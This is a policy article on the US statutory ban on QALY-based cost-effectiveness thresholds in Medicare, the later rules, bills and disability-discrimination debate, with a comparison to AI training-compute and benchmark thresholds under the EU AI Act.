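# Laws that forbid a metric as a decision threshold: the US ban on quality-adjusted life years and the case of AI compute and benchmark scores

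## Quality-adjusted life years, AI scores and decision thresholds

A decision threshold is a fixed value of some measure that settles a decision once a case crosses it. Examples include blood-alcohol limits for drivers and income limits for welfare benefits. Legislatures usually set such thresholds themselves or let an agency set them, and much more rarely forbid one. In 2010, the US Congress passed a health reform that barred Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, from using the quality-adjusted life year (QALY) as a threshold for coverage or payment.

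In artificial intelligence, by contrast, lawmakers have attached legal duties to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation, and some proposals would attach duties to test scores. Critics of these metrics could one day ask for a ban like the one in health care. That possibility raises the questions of whether a statute can stop people from using a metric to settle decisions, and what those who relied on it do next.

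### The QALY and its price

QALYs are years of life multiplied by a weight for health. Full health has a weight of 1 and a state as bad as death has a weight of 0, so two years at a weight of 0.5 make one QALY. Some scales allow negative weights for states that people judge worse than death. QALYs are meant to allow comparison between diseases, and between treatment and prevention. Medical studies tend to report outcomes specific to one disease, such as heart attacks or tumour growth, and Neumann and Weinstein (2010) point out in *Legislating against Use of Cost-Effectiveness Information* that these outcomes do not permit such comparisons.

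The weights come from questionnaires. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which recommends treatments for public funding in England, prefers one on which patients rate their mobility, self-care, daily activities, pain and anxiety, each on a five-step scale. A formula then turns the answers into a single weight that reflects how the general public values that state of health, according to a 2026 briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office.

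Suppose a treatment costs $90,000 more than existing care and raises the weight from 0.5 to 0.8 for five years, without lengthening life. It yields (0.8 − 0.5) × 5 = 1.5 extra QALYs. The cost-per-QALY ratio is the extra cost divided by the extra QALYs:

$90,000 ÷ 1.5 = $60,000 per QALY

The treatment passes a threshold of $100,000 and fails one of $50,000. The calculation doesn't show which threshold is right. *Cost-effectiveness threshold* (2016), a glossary entry from YHEC, a health economics consultancy in York, defines the threshold as the most a decision maker is prepared to pay for a unit of health and describes it as a guide to interpreting the ratio.

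Americans have used both $50,000 and $100,000 as thresholds. Neumann and Weinstein give $100,000 as their example, but $50,000 has a longer history. *The Value of Care and QALY*, from the US managed care journal AJMC, describes more than two decades in which researchers cited it to argue for or against particular treatments. NICE used a range of £20,000 to £30,000 until April 2026 and now uses £25,000 to £35,000. Of 19 high-income countries in a 2026 review that POST cites, 15 use QALYs in their decisions, but only England, Ireland and the Netherlands have a formal, explicit cost-per-QALY threshold.

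### Training compute and other measures of AI

To train an AI model, developers run large amounts of data through it and adjust its parameters, the numerical values that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, not the speed at which they are performed, and is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, compares it to the distance a car has travelled.

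For language models in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, a rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments that developers split text into. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct it. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is above the threshold of 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act but below the 10^26 in a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump has since revoked.

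A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip at its full rated speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At half speed, training the example model in a week would take about 380,000 of those chips. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) accept either method and allow an error of 30%. An error of that size would not move the example model across either threshold, but a model estimated at 8 × 10^24 operations might actually have used slightly more than 10^25.

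There is some disagreement about which training computation to count. After pretraining, the main stage of training, developers run further stages that make the model more useful. The AI Act counts these too, along with the operations spent on generating artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count pretraining alone, partly because the later stages usually added only about 1% to the total. That reason is weaker now. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Commission's research service, describes a shift away from the period when capability gains came mainly from a distinct pretraining phase.

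A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score and compare models. It measures a model's performance, whereas compute measures what went into building the model. One of the best-known benchmarks, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Random guessing scores 25% on average. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025.

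A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a particular thing, often a dangerous one. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of novices who attempt simulated versions of key steps in a biological attack, with and without access to a model. The evaluators measure how much access raises their success rate.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Researchers take text that was not in the training data, note the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity, which is the same quantity on another scale, of 4. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki,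 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes pretraining loss as a common basis for safety standards across AI companies. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) explains that OpenAI's published losses come from a fixed dataset drawn from the company's own code. Losses measured on different text are not directly comparable. Pretraining loss also leaves out the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes, models learn to write code and solve science problems.

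These AI measures are all proxies for the harm a model might do, which is harder to measure. Compute is the least direct. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, still call it a crude proxy for capabilities and a cruder one for risk. The cost-per-QALY ratio directly measures value for money for anyone who accepts its health weights, and the main dispute is over whether those weights are fair. The dispute over compute is mostly about accuracy, so an argument for banning one of these numbers does not automatically apply to the other.

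### What a number can do in law

A figure such as $60,000 per QALY or 3.6 × 10^25 operations has legal effect only when a law gives it one, and that effect can be strong or weak.

A metric has the most influence when it alone determines the decision. A payer that must refuse everything above $50,000 per QALY has to refuse the example treatment, however good the other arguments for it. A threshold that determines whether a legal duty applies is a trigger. Under the trigger in the 2023 US order, developers had to notify the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the model could do.

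A law can also use the number to create a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion that stands unless the affected party disproves it. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", which Erben and colleagues explain as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer of the example model would have to show that it lacks such capabilities, and would have to notify the Commission however good its argument was. The same number can thus determine whether a developer must notify and create a presumption about what its model can do. Anyone drafting a ban would need to consider both uses.

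The number may instead be one piece of evidence among several, which requires no special statute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that a US court deciding whether a developer could have foreseen some harm might consider training compute along with the model's capabilities, its safeguards and the setting in which it was used. Neumann and Weinstein similarly wanted cost-per-QALY ratios to be considered alongside fairness and the needs of vulnerable groups.

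NICE's threshold is a range rather than a single figure, and for more severe illnesses NICE multiplies the QALYs gained by 1.2 or 1.7 before it compares the ratio of cost to QALYs with that range. YHEC adds that when a ratio falls close to a threshold, uncertainty about the estimate may affect the outcome. NICE's threshold therefore works as something between a decision rule and a presumption. Conversely, officials who are allowed to treat a number only as evidence could follow it in every case, and the number would then decide the outcome without any law requiring it.

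### Why lawmakers draw bright lines

Legal scholars discuss this choice as one between rules and standards. "Do not drive above 55 miles per hour" is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or agency decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules typically take more effort to create, because somebody has to work out the right answer in advance. Standards tend to take more effort to use, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them later.

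Rules are therefore most useful where similar cases come up often, as they do in health care. NICE has made more than 1,500 recommendations since 2000, and a fixed threshold means it doesn't have to argue each time about what health is worth. Rules suit AI less well. Erben and colleagues would use compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and an agency could probably judge so few individually.

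The better case for a bright line in AI rests on Kaplow's point that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires of them. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but it can only guess how an agency will later judge the finished model. Developers far below the line also benefit, because they can easily tell that the duties do not apply to them.

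Numerical thresholds are also easier to review. If an agency finds that a model exceeded 10^25 operations, an outsider with the records can redo the arithmetic, and Heim and Koessler note that companies renting out computing power could verify the total without disclosing a developer's secrets. A judge has much less to check if the finding is that a model is "too dangerous". Officials who use discretion also make mistakes, and those are harder to see. Neumann and Weinstein make a related point about health care, arguing that avoiding explicit ratios perpetuates "implicit rationing and hidden biases".

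A bright-line rule catches some cases it should not and misses some it should catch. Lawyers call such a rule overinclusive and underinclusive. A compute threshold, for example, may cover a very large model that is harmless and miss a small one that is dangerous. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes how a small drug-discovery tool called MegaSyn, when set to look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones, found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Small measurement errors can also have large effects near the line. If the example treatment actually raised the health weight to 0.9 instead of 0.8, it would yield 2 QALYs at $45,000 each, and a payer with a threshold of $50,000 per QALY would have to reverse its decision.

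Kaplow separates this problem from the choice between rules and standards. A rule can be simple or complicated, and a more complicated one can fit its purpose better. NICE's severity multipliers and its separate range of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for very rare diseases are examples. The 2023 US order also set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A legislature that objects to a threshold's errors can therefore refine it, move it or weaken it to a presumption. Forbidding it is more drastic and leaves open how to decide the cases instead.

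It may also be unclear how much a ban forbids. Congress prohibited the use of the QALY "as a threshold", and Neumann and Weinstein, writing within months of the law's passage, could not tell how much that wording ruled out. On a narrow reading, researchers could still calculate cost-per-QALY ratios and use them as evidence when comparing treatments, provided that nobody treated a figure such as $100,000 as a cutoff. Neumann and Weinstein feared a broader reading, which would make the analysis suspect and lead researchers to do less of it. According to AJMC, the $50,000 yardstick remained in use after the ban. That is weak evidence about Medicare, because researchers can keep citing a yardstick even if no federal payer applies it.

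## What the 2010 health law forbids

The ban on QALY thresholds is a two-sentence provision that Congress enacted in the Affordable Care Act of 2010 as section 1182(e) of the Social Security Act. The rest of section 1182 restricts how Medicare may use comparative effectiveness research, which compares how well different treatments work. The section appears in the U.S. Code under the title *Limitations on certain uses of comparative clinical effectiveness research*.

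### The wording of section 1182(e)

The first sentence applies to the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), a nonprofit corporation that the Act set up to compare treatments and publish its findings. PCORI may not "develop or employ" a figure in dollars per QALY as a threshold for establishing which care is cost-effective or recommended. The word "develop" means PCORI cannot draw up a threshold for others, even if it never applies one itself. PCORI doesn't decide what insurers cover, but they might rely on its recommendations, as Persad (2015) points out in *Priority Setting, Cost-Effectiveness, and the Affordable Care Act*. A threshold from a body that Congress created could also look like an official endorsement of the values behind it.

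Under the second sentence, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, whose department runs Medicare, may not "utilize" the measure as a threshold to determine coverage, reimbursement or incentive programmes in Medicare. This covers whether Medicare pays for a treatment, how much it pays, and any bonuses or penalties it uses to influence doctors and hospitals. Congress left out "develop" here, so the department can still work out what a QALY is worth for other purposes. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2025* (Kearsley, 2025) includes a dollar value per QALY among the department's standard figures for analysing the effects of regulations.

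The second sentence also does not mention dollars, referring only to "such an adjusted life year". "Such" probably points back to the dollar ratio, which would mean that both sentences concern the same measure. Read literally, though, the second sentence might stop Medicare from refusing treatments that yield less than, say, a tenth of a QALY, whatever they cost.

Both sentences also cover any "similar measure" that "discounts the value of a life because of an individual's disability". Without those words, an agency could have avoided the ban by slightly changing the formula and renaming it. The Act doesn't define a QALY or specify how similar a measure has to be, but the quoted wording does provide a test of whether a measure counts a year of life for less when the person living it is disabled.

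Persad illustrates the point with an imaginary patient, Caroline, who is 30 and has a hearing impairment and bone cancer in one leg. Amputation would give her 50 more years. If losing the leg lowers her health weight to 0.7, the operation yields 50 × 0.7 = 35 QALYs. If an analyst also counted her hearing impairment and used a weight of 0.6, the yield would fall to 30 QALYs, and the operation would look like worse value for Caroline than for a patient with normal hearing. Persad argues that the Act forbids only the deduction for her hearing. Subsection (d)(3) protects research into how likely a treatment is to cause disability, so PCORI may take the lost leg into account. The equal value of life years gained (evLYG), which gives every added year the same weight whatever the patient's health, appears to comply with the Act.

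### What the ban leaves free

Section 1182(e) does not bind private insurers. An insurer that refused every treatment above $100,000 per QALY would not violate it, though the insurer might face claims under other laws. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), a private body that assesses the value of medicines, uses QALYs as a starting point, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *House Passes QALY Ban Bill* (2024).

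Among public insurers, the ban covers only Medicare. It does not cover Medicaid, the joint federal and state programme for people on low incomes, or the health system for veterans. The Washington Examiner's *House votes to ban use of ‘quality-adjusted life years’* notes that these programmes treat many disabled patients. This is a large omission for anyone who sees the ban as a protection against discrimination.

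Federal regulators can also keep using QALYs. Persad quotes a 2006 article by the legal scholar Matthew Adler, who found that the Food and Drug Administration had repeatedly relied on them in rulemaking. The Environmental Protection Agency had experimented with a closely related measure, and the White House budget office had given QALYs a qualified endorsement in its guide to regulatory analysis. Section 1182(e) doesn't prohibit any of this, because none of it sets a threshold for Medicare.

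### How much "as a threshold" rules out

If PCORI published a list of three treatments that cost $20,000, $60,000 and $140,000 per QALY, the narrow reading of the ban would allow the list unless PCORI also set a cutoff and recommended only the treatments below it. On the broad reading, the list could be unlawful even without a cutoff. Neumann and Weinstein thought the Act pointed to the broad reading. They objected that PCORI's findings were supposed to inform decisions without dictating them, and they saw little reason to withhold ratios that nobody had to follow.

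Legal scholars have disagreed too. Barry Furrow, whom Persad quotes, wrote that the provision "appears to explicitly block study of a treatment's cost-effectiveness". Nicholas Bagley argued that PCORI may rank treatments by cost per QALY, or weigh that figure against other considerations, as long as no fixed value decides the outcome. Stephen Mikochik agreed with Bagley that the Act restricts very little, but considered this a catastrophe for disabled people.

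Persad takes a middle position. Bagley's argument resembles the Supreme Court's 2003 holding on university admissions, that a university could weigh an applicant's race as one factor but could not set quotas. The Court has since turned against race-conscious admissions. Persad finds a closer parallel in employment cases under the Americans with Disabilities Act. By 2012 no federal appeals court required a dismissed worker to prove that disability was the only reason for the dismissal. By analogy, a court might find that PCORI had broken the law whenever QALYs played a substantial part in a recommendation, with or without a cutoff.

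The text seems to favour Bagley on this point. Congress put "as a threshold" in both sentences of section 1182(e) and left it out of a related ban in the same section, so the words presumably make a difference. In the employment cases, courts applied statutes without that phrase. A research institute may still avoid QALYs altogether in case a court adopts the broad reading, which could then prevail in practice even if no court does.

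### The other limits in section 1182

A related ban, subsection (c)(1), stops the Secretary from using certain research in Medicare decisions in a way that values extra life for an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person less than extra life for other people. Because the subsection doesn't mention thresholds, Persad concludes that it goes further than section 1182(e) and that Medicare could not use QALYs to set priorities among life-extending treatments, even as one factor among many.

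That conclusion needs a qualification, because subsection (c)(1) covers only evidence from research conducted under the part of the Act that set up PCORI, while section 1182(e) applies regardless of the number's source. Suppose ICER calculated a cost-per-QALY ratio from its own research and Medicare weighed it as one consideration, without a cutoff. Section 1182(e), read narrowly, would not apply because there is no threshold, and neither would subsection (c)(1), because the research isn't PCORI's.

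Subsection (c)(2) makes an exception that lets Medicare compare how well alternative treatments extend life, even where a patient's age, disability or terminal illness affects the result. Persad finds the wording ambiguous. A drug might be equally likely to extend the lives of two cancer patients, Alice and Bill, but give Alice more years because her disease is less advanced. Medicare could favour Alice if the exception lets it count years, but not if the exception covers only whether a treatment works at all. Persad sees nothing in the statute that requires the stricter interpretation.

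Neumann and Weinstein complained that, taken literally, the law forbids Medicare to value an extra month for a 100-year-old in a vegetative state differently from many healthy years for a child. That example is much weaker if Medicare may count years, since a month is far less than many years. But Medicare would still have to value a month in a vegetative state the same as a month in good health.

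The remaining limits are mostly about procedure and patients' choices:

- Medicare may use PCORI's research in coverage decisions only through an open process that includes public comment and considers the effects on different groups of patients.
- The part of the Act that set up PCORI does not authorise Medicare to refuse coverage solely on the basis of comparative effectiveness research.
- Medicare may not use PCORI's research to stop patients from choosing a treatment because of how they weigh a longer life against the risk of disability, or with the intent to discourage them. It may still charge different copayments according to cost or type of service.

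These provisions do not generally forbid considering cost. Persad finds that the Act sets different rules for different bodies. PCORI may not let an existing disability count against a patient, but it may consider age. Medicare must disregard both when it uses PCORI's research to value extra life. The limits are even tighter for essential health benefits, the categories of care that many private plans must cover. Persad worries that these inconsistent rules will hamper cost control without improving health much, but thinks Medicare could still set priorities by counting added years of life and ignoring their quality.

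### Where the ban came from

The US government objected to QALYs long before 2010. Oregon wanted to rank treatments for its Medicaid programme and pay only for those above a certain point on the list, which required federal permission. The Department of Health and Human Services refused in 1992. According to Persad, it argued that the plan disadvantaged disabled people by ranking treatments that both lengthened life and improved its quality above treatments that only lengthened it. The Health Secretary, Louis Sullivan, defended the decision in a New York Times article on 1 September 1992, "Oregon Health Plan is Unfair to the Disabled", which the Cancer Support Community cited in 2022. The department's objection was broader than the one in the 2010 Act, because it opposed counting even disabilities that a treatment causes, such as Caroline's lost leg.

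Expert opinion was moving toward QALYs. In 1996 a US panel of doctors, economists and ethicists recommended them as the standard measure for cost-effectiveness studies. An early draft of the provisions on PCORI would have let it assess "efficiency and value", including effects on quality of life. By the time Congress passed the Act, the ban on thresholds had replaced that mandate.

Neumann and Weinstein connect the change to the politics of the time. Opponents claimed the reform would create "death panels" of officials who would decide which patients deserved care, and the law's drafters wanted to avoid anything resembling one. Neumann and Weinstein also detected "a certain xenophobia" towards Britain, where NICE judged treatments by their cost per QALY.

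The limits had supporters with very different aims. Persad traces many of the limits to conservative opponents of the reform, such as Senator Michael Enzi of Wyoming, and to anti-abortion campaigners. Disability organisations and the pharmaceutical industry, which stands to lose sales when a payer refuses expensive drugs, also welcomed them. Conservatives mostly worried that elderly patients would lose access to costly last-chance treatments, whereas liberal supporters were more concerned about fair treatment for disabled people. These differences make it hard to settle the meaning of "threshold" by asking what Congress wanted.

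### Price negotiation and the disability rule

Lawmakers and officials have since tried to cover what the 2010 ban missed. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave Medicare the power to negotiate the prices of some drugs. When negotiating, Medicare must consider comparative effectiveness research, but it may not use that research in a way that gives less value to extending the life of someone elderly, disabled or terminally ill. The clause resembles subsection (c)(1), but Medicare's 2023 guidance describes it as applying to all comparative effectiveness research, not only PCORI's. For these drugs, it would bar Medicare from weighing a QALY-based valuation of added life from ICER, even without a cutoff.

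Under the guidance for the 2022 Act, Medicare can still consider a study's findings on clinical effectiveness, risks and harms if the study clearly separates them from the QALYs it uses to value longer life. This is milder than the prohibition on QALYs described in Managed Healthcare Executive's summary of the Act. The negotiation programme is still operating, and *Medicare sets 2028 prices for 13 new drugs under Biden-era law* (Gardner, 2026) reported its latest prices in November 2026.

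In May 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services added a wider restriction to its rules under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which forbids disability discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. The provision, *Value assessment methods* (2024) in the Code of Federal Regulations, bars these organisations from using any measure that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability" to deny disabled people equal access to a service or benefit. It mentions neither QALYs nor thresholds. It covers state Medicaid programmes and hospitals, and it applies even when the measure is only one consideration. Families USA (2024), a health advocacy group, read the proposed version as banning QALYs outside narrowly defined research but still allowing the evLYG.

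The 2024 rule is narrower than the 2010 ban in one respect, because it covers only the valuation of longer life. Suppose a treatment costs $60,000 per QALY and improves health without lengthening life. Medicare would breach section 1182(e) if it refused the treatment under a $50,000 threshold. If a state Medicaid programme did the same, the 2024 rule would not obviously apply, since there is no life extension to discount. While the rule was still a proposal, the Partnership to Improve Patient Care (PIPC, 2023) stressed that section 1182(e) "is not limited to 'life extension'".

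The provision on value assessment has survived a legal challenge. Seventeen states sued over the 2024 rules, and those still in the case in 2026 wanted the court to strike down all of the rules. The federal government then settled. Texas, Alaska, Florida and HHS asked the judge in their *Joint Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026) to remove only the provisions on serving disabled people in the community instead of in institutions. The judge agreed on 23 September 2026, and DREDF, a disability rights organisation, reports that the other parts of the rules are unaffected. However, the judge dismissed the states' remaining claims without prejudice, so the states could bring them again.

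### Bills to extend the ban

Supporters of the ban have also sought a statute, which is harder to repeal than a regulation. H.R. 485, a Republican bill from January 2023, would have extended section 1182(e) to federal health programmes generally. The House passed it by 211 votes to 208 on 7 February 2024. The last action recorded in ProPublica's *H.R.485* is the bill's referral to the Senate Finance Committee the next day. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

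The vote followed party lines, although opposition to QALYs had not always done so. In the House debate, published by govinfo, a supporter of the bill pointed out that the Democrats' 2020 platform had promised never to let QALYs be used to deny coverage to disabled people. Democrats objected mainly to the bill's breadth. In committee they warned that it could undermine the new drug-price negotiations unless it protected some tools for judging cost-effectiveness, according to Citeline's *House QALY Bill Overreach Threatens Medicare Price Negotiation Program, Democrats Warn*. One leading Democrat called it a "Trojan horse", according to the Pink Sheet's *QALY Bill Clears House But Its Vague Ban Against ‘Similar Measures’*. Researchers at Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital feared that the ban on "similar measures" would discourage comparative research in general, and that drug companies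 might conclude they no longer needed to measure quality of life in trials.

Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, introduced a successor in the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2025, the *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025*. It would make several changes to section 1182(e):

- The ban would bind every federal agency and state, in any federal health care programme. It would also cover the private companies that run Medicare and Medicaid plans.
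- "Similar measure" would include measures that give less value to extending life because of age or terminal illness, as well as disability.
- No agency or state could waive the ban, even for an experiment. Oregon had needed a federal waiver for its ranking.

The bill keeps the words "as a threshold", so the dispute between the narrow and broad readings would continue in many more programmes. It also takes its language on age and terminal illness from subsection (c)(1) but omits the exception that lets Medicare compare how well treatments extend life. Opponents could then argue that a measure that counts added years is a forbidden "similar measure", because it will usually show smaller gains for the old and the terminally ill. This makes the researchers' concern about that phrase more plausible.

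PIPC's *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act* (2025) presents the bill as building on the protections of 2010 and 2022. The official record on govinfo, last updated in March 2026, lists no action after the House referred the bill to two committees on the day Cammack introduced it. The new rules would apply from January 2027, the month the current Congress ends and unpassed bills lapse.

Some states have restricted QALYs without waiting for Congress. Oklahoma passed a law in 2020 that bars its agencies from using cost-per-QALY thresholds. In 2024 Oregon, whose ranking had led to the federal refusal in 1992, restricted the use of QALYs in its Medicaid decisions.

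In June 2026 Cammack also proposed a broader ban in the U.S. House of Representatives, in an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It dropped the word "threshold" and would have barred the Secretary of Defense from using QALYs at all in decisions on coverage, payment or access under TRICARE, the health programme for military families. The amendment also named disability-adjusted life years, a related measure of health lost to illness and early death, and covered measures that discount the value of improving a life as well as extending it. The House passed its defence bill in July by 216 votes to 214. *Congresswoman Kat Cammack Secures Ten Amendments in House-Passed National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), from Cammack's office, does not include the ban on QALYs in its list of her amendments that the House adopted.

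## Whether the QALY discriminates against disabled people

The main argument for banning QALY thresholds is that they discriminate against disabled people, but many health economists deny this. Critics usually cite treatments that lengthen a disabled person's life, while defenders tend to cite treatments that improve it, and the arithmetic works differently in the two cases.

### Ten more years for two patients

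Suppose two people have different fatal diseases, and a drug for each disease would give the patient ten more years. The first patient would spend those years in full health, at a weight of 1.0. The second would spend them with a permanent disability that the drug doesn't affect, at a weight of 0.6. A payer with a threshold of $100,000 per QALY would pay at most:

First patient: 10 × 1.0 × $100,000 = $1,000,000

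Second patient: 10 × 0.6 × $100,000 = $600,000

If each drug cost $800,000, the payer would cover the first and refuse the second. According to *Does a patient's health potential affect the social valuation of health services?*, critics call this "double jeopardy" because the second patient has the disability and then gets lower priority for life-saving treatment. If the weight were zero, the payer would refuse even the cheapest drug that only lengthened life.

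*How To Advance The Debate Over QALYs* (Doctor and Lakdawalla, 2024) traces the gap to the assumptions that sicker people gain fewer QALYs from the same added time and that a QALY is worth the same to everyone. Dropping either could close the gap. The payer could count all ten years in full, or it could pay about $167,000 per QALY for the second patient, so that six QALYs also came to $1,000,000. Doctor and Lakdawalla would keep the first assumption, because people plainly prefer good health to poor health, and drop the second, because sicker patients will pay more for a small improvement. Lakdawalla discloses recent income from several drug companies, which stand to gain when payers value treatments more highly.

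In practice, payers decide which drugs to cover and do not choose between individual patients. The bioethicist Greg Bognar therefore defends QALYs by arguing that once a payer covers a drug, everyone who needs it can have it. A wheelchair user with cancer would get the same cancer drug as anyone else. This is a good answer for diseases that affect disabled and non-disabled people alike, but not for diseases that cause lasting disability, because almost everyone who needs those drugs is disabled. The disability advocate Ari Ne'eman compared Bognar's defence to saying that people without cystic fibrosis can't get cystic fibrosis drugs either.

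Both arguments appear in *Quality-Adjusted Life Years and the Devaluation of Life with Disability*, a report by the National Council on Disability (2019), an independent federal agency that advises the President and Congress. The report gives the example of two wheelchair users, Connie and Bill, who each have four years to live at a weight of 0.5. Connie's drug would extend that to 20 years at the same weight, a gain of 8 QALYs. Bill's would give him 20 years in full health, a gain of 18. If the drugs cost the same and the payer can afford only one, it will choose Bill's.

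This example is less persuasive than it looks, because Bill gains more from his drug than Connie does from hers, so some preference for his seems reasonable. The philosopher John Harris, whose 1987 article the report cites, would still object, because he thought everyone is entitled to be treated as an equal and that it is therefore unjust to favour extending the lives of people whom treatment can restore to perfect health.

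### Whose judgement sets the weights

Disability organisations also object to the source of the weights. Researchers often derive them from the time trade-off, in which people say how many years in full health would be as good as a longer period with an impairment. If respondents judge 17 healthy years equal to 20 years of blindness, the weight for blindness is 17 ÷ 20 = 0.85. The National Council on Disability cites a finding that 76% of studies use the preferences of the general public, most of whom do not have the condition being valued. DREDF's *Pharmaceutical Analyses Based on the QALY Violate Disability Nondiscrimination Law* (2021) argues that these respondents undervalue life with a disability and that the error carries over into the QALY.

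Some evidence supports this. The National Council on Disability describes a British survey of more than 1,000 people in which 24% said that needing a wheelchair for life would be worse than death. But disabled people generally report being about as satisfied with their lives as other people. One study found this even among patients with locked-in syndrome, who cannot move part or all of their bodies. The questionnaires can also misdescribe disability. An older version of the one NICE prefers has "I am confined to bed" as its worst answer about mobility, and no answer that fits someone who cannot walk but gets around easily in a wheelchair.

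The public can overestimate or underestimate how bad a condition is. Steve Pearson, then ICER's president, told the council that healthy people may dismiss psoriasis as a rash, while patients find it painful and awful. Pearson would keep surveying the public but tell respondents what patients say about the condition. David Wasserman, a bioethicist at the National Institutes of Health, thought respondents would almost surely disregard that information.

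Surveying disabled people instead would create a different problem. If it raised the second patient's weight from 0.6 to 0.9, the payer would pay more for a drug that lengthened the patient's life but less for one that cured the disability. The table shows the highest price the payer would accept in each case at $100,000 per QALY, assuming the cure lasts for ten years that the patient would have lived anyway.

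| Weight for life with the disability | Ten more years with the disability | Ten years free of the disability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| 1.0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

The two prices always add up to $1,000,000, so no choice of weight can raise both. More accurate weights would address the complaint about prejudiced surveys, but disabled patients might then lose access to treatments that many of them want. John, Millum and Wasserman, in *How to Allocate Scarce Health Resources Without Discriminating Against People With Disabilities*, call this problem the "QALY trap" and propose to escape it by giving somewhat more priority to people who are worse off.

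### What sicker patients stand to gain

In *QALY Ban Could Harm People with Disabilities and Chronic Illness*, a 2024 commentary on H.R. 485, Kaplan, Neumann and colleagues reply that researchers developed QALYs in response to inequities in health spending, and that QALYs or related methods are the best way to ensure fair treatment. They add that expert panels have "roundly refuted" the charge of discrimination. The panels' judgment should carry some weight on how the measure works, but less on whether it is fair, because physicians and scientists have no special authority on fairness.

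A more specific defence is that people in poor health have more to gain. Someone at a weight of 0.3 could in principle gain 0.7 QALYs a year from a cure, while someone at 0.9 could gain only 0.1. According to Managed Healthcare Executive, researchers at Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital argued in 2023 that analyses using QALYs may therefore show more benefit for people with severe or disabling conditions. STAT News' *The much-maligned 'quality-adjusted life year' is a vital tool for health care* (2023), an opinion piece, gives the example of spinal muscular atrophy, a rare and often fatal disease of newborns. Analyses using QALYs suggested that a treatment was worth its price of several million dollars because it saved children's lives and could improve their development.

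Pearson similarly told the National Council on Disability that a patient's starting weight doesn't matter, because a drug that raises it from 0.3 to 0.5 yields as many QALYs as one that raises it from 0.8 to 1.0. This is right for treatments that only improve quality of life. When a treatment only lengthens life, however, the patient's weight determines how many QALYs each added year yields, as it does for the second patient above.

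DREDF illustrates the harm with Trikafta, a cystic fibrosis drug that ICER calculated to cost about $1.1 million per QALY. DREDF blames this figure partly on the low weight that the public gives to life with reduced lung function. The weight can explain only a small part of the problem, and the main obstacle was the drug's price relative to its benefits. Even if the weight averaged 0.6 and ICER had instead counted every added year in full, the cost per QALY would have been at least $660,000, still far above any usual threshold.

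A study of Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a genetic disease that progressively weakens the muscles, provides stronger evidence for the critics. *Discriminatory Properties of the Quality-Adjusted Life Year Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* (2024) modelled a hypothetical treatment for patients at different stages of the disease. For those who could no longer walk, no treatment was cost-effective at a threshold of $100,000 per QALY or less, even if it was free.

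A free drug can fail this test because the calculation includes the cost of caring for patients during the years they gain. Suppose an added year has a weight of 0.4 and requires $60,000 of care. At $100,000 per QALY, the year is worth $40,000, less than the care costs, so the payer would do better by its own standard if the patient did not live longer. If the year counted in full, it would be worth $100,000 and the drug could pass. The drug would fail even at full weight if care cost $120,000. A ban on QALYs would not remove the part of the disadvantage that comes from high care costs, because a payer that compared costs with years of life would reach the same result.

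A second Duchenne study, *The Paradox of Life Extension with Traditional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, found that a hypothetical treatment that delayed death was worth less than one that only slowed the disease. Three of its authors worked for Sarepta Therapeutics, which sells Duchenne drugs, and two others had consulted for the company. These ties are a reason for caution about the model's assumptions, although anyone can check the basic arithmetic.

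### Rationing without the measure

Defenders also argue that a ban would not stop payers from refusing treatments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Health Care Rationing* summarises the economists' view that rationing is unavoidable and best done openly, using good evidence. The opinion piece in STAT News warns that without QALYs, insurers might restrict expensive drugs on cost alone, even when disabled patients would benefit greatly from them.

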